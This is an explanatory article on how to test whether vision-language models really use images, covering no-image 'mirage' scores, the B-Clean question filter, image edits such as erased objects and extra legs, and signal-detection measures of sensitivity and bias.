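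Another of their experiments shows why testing only with blank images is not enough. They trained a version of the model on valid images and black ones, but no wrong ones. It learned to recognise black images and stopped producing mirages for them entirely, but it produced mirages for 91.6 percent of the wrong images. A tester should therefore also try wrong images, preferably ones similar to the right image. If the question is about a chest X-ray, another patient's chest X-ray is a much harder test than a photograph of a beach.

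### Accuracy without the image

The second result, accuracy, often surprises people more than the mirages do. Asadi and colleagues express it as a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

MicroVQA is a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, with five options each. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8 percent) correctly without the images and 61.5 percent with them. Its mirage score is therefore 43.8 ÷ 61.5 = 0.71, and the gain from the images is 17.7 percentage points. Asadi and colleagues scored four models this way across six benchmarks, and the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical ones towards the top.

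These ratios include lucky guesses. Random guessing gets about 20 percent on MicroVQA, so a model that scored 61.5 percent with images and guessed randomly without them would still have a mirage score of 0.33. The problem is worse for yes/no questions, such as the 430 in the radiology set VQA-RAD. A model that scored 70 percent on those with images and guessed randomly without them would have a mirage score of 0.71, the same as GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies gives a fairer figure. For GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, it is (43.8 − 20) ÷ (61.5 − 20) = 0.57, so the model still kept more than half of its above-chance accuracy without seeing the microscope images.

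Asadi and colleagues also state that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their own question counts don't fit this claim for Gemini-3-Pro. It answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without images (32.1 percent) and scored 68.8 percent with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9 percent without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The counts may come from a different run, but the general claim looks too strong.

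### Throwing out the questions that models answer blind

One remedy is to remove the questions that can be answered from the text. Asadi and colleagues call their version B-Clean. The tester runs every candidate model in mirage mode, removes each question that at least one of them answered correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. This removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks, leaving 240 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM, and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects.

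| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 39.1% |
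| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 72.8% |

GPT-5.1 answered 37 of the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions correctly, and it may well have used the images for some of them, even though its score of 15.4 percent is below the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five options. The only questions left are those that each model answered wrongly from the text. A model that ignored the images would score zero on them if it repeated its earlier answers, and about 20 percent if it picked at random again. Most models would score somewhere in between without using the images, because they partly repeat themselves, so there is no single chance level.

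They are still very few. One reading is that the images seldom overturned a wrong answer suggested by the text. But the surviving questions probably also include the hardest ones and any whose official answer is wrong. A model well trained on the subject will tend to be marked wrong on that last group with or without the image.

B-Clean also removes good questions. Suppose three models guess independently on five-option questions that nobody could answer without the picture. Each gets 20 percent right by luck, so the procedure removes 1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent of these questions. With ten models it would remove 89 percent.

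The number of surviving questions suggests that the text of most MicroVQA questions raises the odds of a right answer somewhat, but that few questions give the answer away outright. If the three models' successes had been unrelated, 219 questions would have survived, close to the actual 240. If certain questions had given their answers away and the rest had not, the models should mostly have succeeded on the same ones, and about half the set or more would have survived. If most questions do help only somewhat, a single model's success or failure without the image is poor evidence of whether a question is compromised. The successes overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where 514 and 428 questions survived, compared with the 354 and 251 expected if the successes were unrelated.

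Asadi and colleagues report that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapping places both times. The gaps between them afterwards were 2.0 points on 514 questions and 1.1 points on 428, differences small enough that they could easily be noise. Gemini-3-Pro came first on all three benchmarks both before and after cleaning. The researchers warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with scores from models outside the original group.

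### Telling the model that the image is missing

Many benchmark designers look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that there is no image and asking it to guess. This method probably misses some of them. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks in mirage mode and again in guess mode, where they added a sentence saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects, higher in guess mode for five, and tied for two. If each mode were equally likely to do better in a subject, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

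They suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question when it recognizes that the image is missing, but also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if there were an image. This may be right, but the experiment involved only one model, GPT-5.1, and there are more ordinary explanations. The added sentence came after a prompt that had already told the model to answer from the image, so the instructions contradicted each other. The added sentence also asked for a reason, which could have changed how the model worked through the question.

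Another possible explanation is that the model remembers the benchmark. The prompts named the dataset, and in a separate test by Asadi and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro scored higher on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt included the name. A model trained on a benchmark's questions may recall them better when the prompt looks like the usual test. To estimate how much the text could contribute, a tester should therefore use the silent version with exactly the same prompt as the main test, and treat the guess-mode score as an additional, lower estimate.

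### A radiology model with no eyes

Asking a model questions without the image reveals only the textual cues it can already use. Asadi and colleagues went further by training a model to find such cues. They took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a tiny text-only language model by current standards, with about 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without any of the X-rays. On the benchmark's held-out test questions, the model beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 percent. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

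Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the base model is unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have learned regularities in how the questions and options go together. For example, if the wrong options in a benchmark tended to be rarer conditions, a model could learn to avoid them without knowing anything about lungs.

This is a serious problem for ReXVQA. The result shows how high a score is possible without seeing the images, which is useful to know before citing a model's score as evidence that it can read X-rays. It doesn't show that a 3-billion-parameter language model is better at radiology than radiologists are. The radiologists presumably hadn't studied 100,000 of the benchmark's own questions, and they would do much better than the text-only model on a patient in front of them. Nor does it show that the leading models used the same patterns, especially as they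 scored lower. B-Clean has an optional step that trains a text-only model in this way and removes the questions it gets right, though Asadi and colleagues didn't use it for the results above.

### Why a correct blind answer proves little about the sighted one

Suppose two models each score 43.8 percent without images and 61.5 percent with them, so their mirage scores are also the same. The first model answers from the text alone only when it has no image, so all its correct answers on the test with images depend on the image. The second uses the image only when the text doesn't suggest an answer, so most of its correct answers on that test come from the text.

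The main limit of removing the image is that it shows a model could have answered from the text, but not whether it did. To find that out, a tester has to change the image instead of removing it.

The comparison gives a minimum for the share of answers that depended on the images. Images can correct some wrong answers and make some right answers wrong, and the gain in accuracy is the difference between the two. So for GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, images must have corrected the answers to at least 17.7 percent of the questions, apart from random variation between runs. The share of answers that depended on the images could be anywhere from 17.7 percent to 100 percent. Even the corrected answers may not have required fine detail, because the gist of an image could be enough to correct an answer.

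Asadi and colleagues propose that if a model's answers hardly change when the image is removed, the model isn't basing them on the image. This holds for a set of answers to varied questions about varied images, but not for a single answer, which might stay the same because the text alone suggests what the picture shows. They don't claim that models never use images, and they describe their account of what happens inside the model as an inference. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels answers given with an image as mirages by comparing them with the answers given without it, then looks for signs of the difference inside the model, but it acknowledges that the label is only a proxy.

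### The same images with differently worded questions

If the wording of benchmark questions is the problem, one solution is to write better questions. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images with questions from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four new questions for each image. The first was a rewrite of the original question, made harder and more dependent on the image. The second combined several simpler questions about the image, and the third combined such questions with the original one. For the fourth, Gemini saw only the image, so it could not reuse the original question's wording. The fourth kind was the hardest for all eleven models tested.

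Singla and colleagues then tested only six smaller models with downloadable weights without the images, partly because of the cost of running the commercial ones. The table shows the original questions and the ones Gemini wrote from the image alone.

| Model | Original, with image | Original, no image | From image alone, with image | From image alone, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
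| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 5.6% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |

Accuracy without images was between about 1 and 9 percent across all the question types, far below the 32 to 50 percent that Asadi and colleagues found. Some of the difference must come from the format, because a model that picks one of five options at random is right a fifth of the time, whereas a random number or name is almost never right. A model that declined to answer would also count as wrong. So these questions are much harder to guess, but the results don't show that small open models rely less on text than the commercial models do.

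Accuracy is lower on the new questions mainly because they are harder. They ask about different things, and human reviewers had to correct 43 percent of the answers that Gemini gave to the questions it had written from the image alone. Singla and colleagues take the lower accuracy as a first sign that models had been relying on the wording of the original questions, but their own test without images suggests that those questions also depended heavily on the image, at least for these six models. Between the original questions and those written from the image alone, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell 27.3 points with images but only 4.8 points without them, because its accuracy without images was already low.

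Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, has the best score on the hardest questions, at 42.0 percent. Yet the paper also concludes that open models do much worse than commercial ones on those questions, scoring 10 to 16 percent against 27 to 38 percent.

Finally, Singla and colleagues tried to remove the reliance on text through training. They used a method called GRPO, in which a model produces several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A correct answer scored 0.7, and correct formatting added 0.3. They trained four versions of Qwen3.5-4B, one on each kind of new question, without changing the vision encoder. On 100 held-out questions of each kind, accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points. On 200 questions from other sources, it rose from 40.9 percent to between 48.6 and 58.4 percent.

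These large improvements are in accuracy, and a correct guess received the same reward as a correct observation. The trained models may look at the image more, reason better about what they see, or guess better. Singla and colleagues note that some of the gain on the held-out questions may also come from better formatting. They don't report a test without images after training. To show that the models relied less on text, they would need to run one and find that accuracy had risen only with the images. Even that result would leave the problem of the two models with identical scores.

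### Results for newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all the models that Asadi and colleagues tested, and the Qwen3.5 models are no longer the newest in their series. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 28 models, including much more recent ones. They used 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science, and had already removed or revised those they found answerable from the text alone.

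Every model did worse without the images, by 14.5 points on average. The models said the image was missing and declined to answer in only 9.2 percent of cases on average, though this rate varied enormously. The ratio in the table is the mirage score.

| Model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Withheld an answer because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.57 | 0.8% |
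| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 0.37 | 48.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 0.36 | 48.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 0.55 | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 0.35 | 51.2% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.96 | 0.5% |

OpenAI's models got much better at noticing that the image was missing. GPT-5.5 withheld an answer for this reason 13.1 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 48.0 percent of the time. Google's models did not improve, with 1.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.8 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 5 never withheld an answer because the image was missing, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 3.0 percent of the time. Newer models can therefore still produce mirages, although OpenAI has already released successors to the GPT-6 models in the table.

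Not all of the remaining 90 percent or so of responses are mirages. Han and colleagues prompted for a final answer in a fixed format, and they counted a guess as an answer even if it came with a warning that the image was missing. Phantom-0's judge would have counted the same response as acknowledging the missing image. Many of the questions also contain enough text about the experiment to allow a sensible attempt at an answer.

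Another weakness of the mirage score is that a model can lower it by declining to answer when the images are missing. GPT-6 Astra's ratio is much lower than Gemini 4 Argon's mostly because it withheld an answer to 48.0 percent of the questions, and each of those counted as wrong. The lower ratio therefore doesn't show that it depends more on images. On the questions it did answer, it was right 38 percent of the time, against 32 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, but it may have chosen the easier questions, so this doesn't show that it is the better guesser. Refusals with the images present raise the score instead. Claude Opus 5.5 returned nothing for 500 of the 1,116 questions, apparently because of safety filters, which pushed its accuracy with images down to 30.6 percent and its ratio up to 0.68. Testers should report refusals separately for both conditions before calculating any ratio.

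Some newer benchmarks leave very little to guess from. In *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), average accuracy fell to 5 percent when models received only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.1 percent with the image. *Beyond Entity Recognition* also tested models with a written description in place of each image, which gave them the gist and some of the details. They did slightly better than with the question alone, but still fell 32 percent short of their results with the image. Adding this test to the blind test partly separates what a model can infer from the type of scene from what it can learn only from the picture. The result depends on the description, though. A model can report a kettle without seeing it if the description mentions one, and has to guess if the description leaves it out.

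## Changing the image and checking whether the description changes

To find out whether the kettle affects the report, a tester can erase it, leave the rest of the kitchen alone and ask the same question again. The wording is then identical for both pictures and the gist nearly so. In the earlier sum, those two terms cancel when the tester subtracts one result from the other:

log-odds with kettle − log-odds without kettle = local evidence with kettle − local evidence without kettle

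This difference was 6.4 in the invented kitchen, and it is zero for a model with no local term.

Suppose a model mentions a kettle when describing a photo of a kitchen. Removing the whole photo also removes the kitchen, so a model that guessed the kettle from the kitchen may change its answer just as one that saw the kettle would. Erasing only the kettle separates the two models, provided the room still looks just as much like a kitchen. Erasing the stove as well would make it look less like one, and the guessing model might then change its answer too.

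### Five ways to change a picture

| Change | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one object and fill in the background | The scene stays almost intact and the right answer flips | A shadow, outline or reflection may remain |
| Replace it with something unlikely, such as a shoe | The model has something new to report | The new object may look pasted in or alter the gist |
| Alter a count or colour | Tests attributes as well as presence | The change may be too small to resolve |
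| Blur the picture or add noise | Easy to increase in steps | Weakens the gist too, and the right answer stays the same |
| Remove some image tokens | Needs no image editing | The remaining tokens may carry the same information |

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tried most of these on models with downloadable weights. Their main test was POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Deleting a random three quarters of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of two of the smaller models by only about 3 percent.

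This is weaker evidence of guessing than it may seem. If an object covers 40 tokens, about ten survive on average, and the chance of losing all 40 is about 1 in 100,000. Even a four-token object loses all its tokens only 32 percent of the time (0.75⁴). Lan and colleagues also point out that the encoder may already have mixed information between patches, so they then altered the pictures directly.

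Blacking out three quarters of the picture lowered accuracy on POPE from between 94 and 98 percent to between 76 and 81 percent, depending on the model. Lan and colleagues consider these drops disproportionately small. But guessing gets about half of the questions right, so when Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 96 to 81 percent, it lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Mixing in 75 percent noise lowered its accuracy to 60 percent and removed more than three quarters of that advantage. A score that falls only slightly may reflect an insensitive measure, as with the blurred photographs in Hirschhorn and Mudrik's human studies.

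Their edits to single objects are more informative. In pictures that contained the object, they first blacked out only its pixels, then the whole rectangle around it. In a further test, they used an image model to replace the object with an unrelated one. The table shows how often each model still described the original object as present.

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
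|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The first edit is a poor way to erase an object, because a black hole in the shape of a baseball glove at the end of a player's arm is still good evidence of a glove. The "yes" answers in the last column are harder to excuse, because the right answer there should always be "no". Qwen3-VL-32B said "yes" 35 percent of the time after a replacement. About half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, and the model's overall accuracy implies that it wrongly said "yes" to only about 4 percent of those. The gist of the scene probably explains much of the gap, since the replaced objects had belonged in their scenes and many of POPE's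 absent objects don't. Some edits may also have left a second glove in view.

Lan and colleagues also recorded the log-odds of "yes". These fell after every edit but stayed well above their level without an image, as the sum would predict if the edit removes the local evidence but leaves the gist. A tester with access to a model's probabilities should record them, because an edit can shift the log-odds substantially without changing the answer.

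### Scoring before-and-after pairs

*BEAF* (2024), short for "before and after", introduced a way to score models on pictures with one object removed, and *Poison as Cure* (2025) sets out the formulas. The tester asks about the removed object, where the right answer changes from "yes" to "no", and about objects the edit didn't touch.

| Question about | Result | Name in *BEAF* |
|---|---|---|
| Removed object | Right both times | True understanding |
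| Removed object | Same answer both times, so wrong once | Stubbornness |
| Removed object | Wrong both times | Ignorance |
| Untouched object | Answer changed for no reason | Indecision |

Each score is a percentage of the questions of that kind. A model is wrong both times about the removed object if it answers that the kettle is absent from the original image and present in the edited one.

Average accuracy can hide these differences. Suppose a tester asks one question about each of 100 pairs of pictures. Fifty questions are about the removed object and fifty are about an untouched one. Here are the results for two invented models.

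| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed object: right both times | 0 | 30 |
| Removed object: unchanged, right once | 50 | 16 |
| Removed object: wrong both times | 0 | 4 |
| Untouched object: right both times | 50 | 30 |
| Untouched object: changed for no reason, right once | 0 | 14 |
| Untouched object: wrong both times | 0 | 6 |
| Correct answers out of 200 | 150 | 150 |

Both models are 75 percent accurate. Model A's answers never change when the image is edited. It gets half of its answers about removed objects right because it answers "yes" to every question, and all of its answers about the other objects right because nothing about them changed. Model B is inconsistent, but it detects most of the removals. Its true understanding score is 60 percent, and Model A's is zero.

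Luck can produce some true understanding. A model that ignores the edit but answers "yes" at random three quarters of the time will be right both times on 0.75 × 0.25 = 19 percent of pairs. It will also be wrong both times on 19 percent, so subtracting one from the other removes the luck:

right both times − wrong both times = share of "yes" before − share of "yes" after

For Model B, the difference is 60 − 8 = 52 percentage points.

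Free descriptions need a slightly different procedure, because a caption that leaves out the kettle doesn't deny that there is one. The tester can generate 20 captions for each picture and count how many mention a kettle. If the count falls from 14 before the edit to 1 after it, the kettle on the stove made a large difference to the captions, but if it only falls to 13, the kettle made little or no difference.

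### Pictures that contradict expectation

An edit tests a model hardest when the answer it would guess without the image is wrong. In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 questions and generated three pictures for each. The expected answer is right for one picture and wrong for the other two. For example, a question about the tall animal with the longest neck comes with a picture of a giraffe and a picture of another animal, such as an elephant with a long neck. In one version of the test, a sentence before the question states a fact that points to the expected answer.

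Given only this text, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 92 percent of the time and never gave either unexpected answer. With the pictures, it answered correctly in 66 percent of the unexpected cases, so the pictures changed its answers most of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model, with 70 percent, and people got 98 percent. These models date from 2024, but two of the side results are still useful to testers.

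The misleading sentence raised GPT-4o's score on the unexpected pictures from 56 to 66 percent. Luo and colleagues suggest that it made clear what the question was about. The same sentence lowered the score of LLaVA-1.5-13B, a weaker model, from 42 to 35 percent. A tester who changes the wording along with the image can't tell which change caused the result.

As pictures became more blurred or pixelated, accuracy on the unexpected answers fell quickly, but accuracy on the expected answers also dropped, to around 50 percent. GPT-4o did worse on the expected answers with a damaged picture than with no picture, so damaging a picture doesn't simply make a model fall back on its text prior. The model may be naming whatever the blur resembles.

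### Extra legs and extra stripes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They added a leg to 91 animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed stars from flags and pieces from chessboards. They then asked models to count, using neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of the time answered every question about the 66 unedited pictures correctly, but averaged 2 percent accuracy on the edited animals.

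Models averaged 17 percent accuracy across all seven kinds of picture, and 76 percent of their answers matched the usual count or other expected answer. The 17 percent overstates accuracy on altered pictures, because one kind, optical illusions, includes the original illusions as well as altered ones in which the right answer is reversed. Models averaged 78 percent on the originals and 24 percent on the altered versions, or about 51 percent together. With only the altered illusions, the overall average would be 13 percent.

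GPT-4.1 showed the usual pattern in an extreme form, scoring 92 percent on the original illusions and 5 percent on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the reverse, scoring 43 percent on the originals and 66 percent on the altered versions. If Vo and colleagues had tested only altered illusions, Sonnet 3.7 would have seemed by far the best at seeing the details, when it may just have leaned towards the answer that was correct for those versions.

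This matters for the newest scores, which are far higher. The table combines results from Vo and colleagues with those that ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, published in spring 2026 for its *Seed2.0* models and their competitors.

| Model | Accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | Vo and colleagues |
| o4-mini | 20.3% | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 30.7% | Vo and colleagues |
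| GPT-5.4 High | 42.8% | ByteDance |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1% | ByteDance |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | ByteDance |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% | ByteDance |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 80.6% | ByteDance |

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since. The improvement is large enough that the 17 percent figure no longer describes what leading models can do. But ByteDance reports only one score per model, and Vo and colleagues' pictures had been public for almost a year. A model that had learned to expect an extra leg in test pictures would do well on the edited animals but start to miscount ordinary ones. Scores on the unedited pictures would show whether this had happened.

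### Rare scenes and each model's own prior

Tests like these assume that every model has the same expectations. But in *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models agreed on the expected answer less than 80 percent of the time. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, therefore measures each model's expectations separately. It has 4,500 image-question pairs about scenes that are rare but possible, such as a square watermelon. Each model answers a multiple-choice question first without the image, which gives its prior, and then with the image. Questions it got right without the image don't count.

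The model can keep its prior answer, switch to the right one, or switch to another wrong one. Ma and colleagues use the term "prior adherence" for how often the model keeps its prior answer.

| Model | Kept its prior answer | Switched to the right answer | Switched to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% | 3.7% |
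| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.3% | 54.9% | 5.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67.1% | 25.4% | 7.5% |

In most of their remaining errors, the three commercial models therefore gave the same answer as they did without the image. The comparison is between an image and no image, so it doesn't hold the gist of the scene fixed. However, the gist of these scenes will usually favour the wrong answer, since watermelons on tables are nearly always round, so a right answer probably requires some local evidence.

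In all six families of open models that Ma and colleagues tested, the largest model kept its prior answer less often than the smallest, by 13 to 26 percentage points. One model kept it more often than the next smaller model in its family, but only by 0.15 points. These overall results suggest that prior adherence falls as models get larger, although Ma and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. Their conclusion may hold for some of the six categories of question, in which they report that larger models sometimes did worse.

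For open models, they also measured how far the image moved the log-odds of the right answer, a quantity they call visual information gain:

gain = log-odds of the right answer with the image − log-odds without it

The median log-odds gain for Qwen3-VL-8B was 10.8, so the image typically multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 50,000. Yet the model kept its prior answer 43 percent of the time. This can happen when the prior is extreme. Suppose that, from the text alone, the odds of the right answer are one to a million, or −13.8 in log-odds. Adding 10.8 brings the log-odds to −3.0, or odds of about 1 to 20, so the model still keeps its prior answer. An accuracy score would treat this case as if the model had not responded to the image at all.

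A further experiment supports this explanation. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on sentences describing rare but real situations, without pictures. The model then kept its prior answer 35 percent of the time, down from 43, and its accuracy rose from 51 to 59 percent. It didn't become noticeably better at guessing the unusual answers without the image (154 correct, against 147 before), so the training seems to have weakened its expectations enough for it to use the visual evidence it already had. Asking the model to reason step by step had the opposite effect, and it kept its prior answer 48 percent of the time.

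### What an unchanged answer can mean

If the tester erases the kettle from the image and the model still reports one, the model may have guessed, but the tester has three other explanations to rule out.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model guessed | Ask about similar kitchens that never had a kettle | The same answer, with similar log-odds |
| Other parts of the picture gave the kettle away | Remove its outline, shadow and steam as well | The report changes once these are gone |
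| The edit was too small to resolve | Enlarge that part of the picture, or make a bigger change | The report changes above a certain size |
| The picture looked artificial | Photograph the real kitchen with and without the kettle | The report changes for the photographs but not for the edited pictures |

In Lan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-4B still reported 75 percent of the objects when only their pixels were blacked out, but 44 percent when the surrounding rectangle was blacked out too. Many of its "yes" answers after the first edit must have depended on the object's outline or immediate surroundings, so it would be a mistake to call all of those answers guesses from the gist of the scene.

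Earlier models had trouble seeing small details. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested whether models could tell if two large circles overlapped, a task where they had no obvious prior expectation that could override the picture. They averaged 87 percent accuracy and did worst when the circles touched or nearly touched. This problem is now mostly solved, as ByteDance reports 98.6 percent for Seed2.0 Pro on the benchmark that includes the task. But models can still miss small edits in complicated pictures. In Vo and colleagues' tests, they noticed changes to logos on shoes 18 percent of the time and changes to the much smaller logos on cars 0.4 percent of the time.

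Size is a less convincing explanation for why models miss the extra legs. Moondream-2B, a tiny model trained to count, got 74 percent of the edited animals right, so the legs were visible enough for at least one model. Vo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from their pictures, which raised the five leading models' average accuracy from 17 to 38 percent and cut the share of expected answers from 76 to 35 percent. They conclude that the background had triggered the expected answers. It may have, but removing it also leaves the model less to search through. A better test of the background's influence would keep the background equally cluttered and change only what it suggests.

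Hints are similarly hard to interpret. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 10 to 61 percent when it received two labelled examples and a warning that the number of legs was unusual. The warning may have led the model to look more carefully at the images, but it also makes "five" the obvious guess for a dog. A tester would have to give the same warning with images of ordinary dogs to tell which happened.

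The most direct check is to ask about the edited detail itself, using a question the model can't answer from its prior expectations alone. *Melange* (2026), a test of social bias, does this with pictures of people who differ in some attribute, such as asking which person looks wealthier. It balances the questions so that a model that always picks the same side scores 50 percent. Seven models scored between 90.5 and 93.1 percent, while their fairness scores on the main test ranged from 8 to 90 percent. The low fairness scores therefore weren't due to a failure to see the attribute.

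Fang and colleagues similarly asked follow-up questions about the captions described earlier, such as the one about women playing soccer near men playing volleyball. In some cases, a model chose the wrong word from the text alone and kept it after receiving the picture. Depending on the model, it could still confirm that soccer was in the picture in 64 to 93 percent of these cases. But it rejected false pairings, such as women playing volleyball, only 16 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 61 percent when the picture had corrected its answer. In many of the cases where the wrong word remained, the models had detected both sports but failed to keep track of who was playing which.

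If a picture looks artificial, a model might treat a fifth leg as a drawing error and give the number of legs the animal was meant to have. This can't fully explain the models' errors, because Vo and colleagues drew their flags and chessboards with ordinary computer code, without an image generator, and the models still averaged only 9 percent on the flags and 26 percent on the chessboards. When Luo and colleagues made some of their pictures more realistic, the task became harder. ViSiP-Bench uses real photographs where it can and fills the gaps with generated images in four styles. A tester who edits pictures should also make some edits that leave the correct answer the same, such as erasing the kettle and painting it back in. If the model's answers change after those edits, the editing itself is affecting them.

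Even when all these checks suggest that the model answered from its prior, it may have encoded the detail without using it. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the vision encoder of a very small model, LLaVA-OneVision with a half-billion-parameter language part. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95 percent of the time. The full model performed at chance, answering "four" for 99 percent of the five-legged animals. They take this to mean that the language part overrides what the encoder detects.

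That probably explains part of the result. But the same model scored only 66 percent at telling four plain rectangles from five, where it had no animal to recognise, so it was also bad at counting. And if only the five-legged pictures went through the step that adds a leg, the probe may have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg.

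## Asking about absent objects that fit the scene

Editing pictures takes time, and the edits can leave traces. A tester can avoid both problems by collecting ordinary photographs of kitchens, some with a kettle and some without, and asking of each one, "Is there a kettle in this picture?" If a model answers "yes" for a kitchen without a kettle, its answer can't have come from seeing one.

The choice of absent object matters because a model that has registered only "kitchen" will still correctly deny that the picture contains a piano or a camel. In the earlier sum, the gist term for a piano is so negative that the answer is "no" without any local evidence. But the gist term for a kettle is positive, so the model has to register the bare stove to answer correctly. An absent object that a tester asks about because it fits the scene, like the kettle, is called a lure.

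### Hits, false alarms and bias

When a model says "yes" to a question about whether a kettle is in the image, the answer is a hit if the kettle is there and a false alarm if it isn't. Saying "yes" more often produces more hits, but also more false alarms. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity, measured by d′ ("d prime"), is how well the answers distinguish present objects from absent ones. Response bias, measured by the criterion, c, is the tendency to say "yes".

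The theory assumes that each picture gives the model some amount of evidence for a kettle. The amounts follow a bell-shaped normal curve for pictures without a kettle, and an equally wide curve, shifted upwards, for pictures with one. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off, and it is negative when the cut-off favours "yes". A tester can calculate both from the two rates:

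d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for a rate of 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. Here are invented results for one model asked about equal numbers of present and absent objects.

| Objects | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the scene | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | −0.77 |
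| Don't fit the scene | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.05 | 0 |

In a test using only pictures that contained the objects, the model would detect the fitting ones 20 percentage points more often. That gain is entirely due to bias, because if the model moved its cut-off for fitting objects to the midpoint, it would detect 70 percent of those present and wrongly report 30 percent of those absent, the same as for the other objects. Accuracy misleads in the opposite direction, making the model look worse at seeing the fitting objects.

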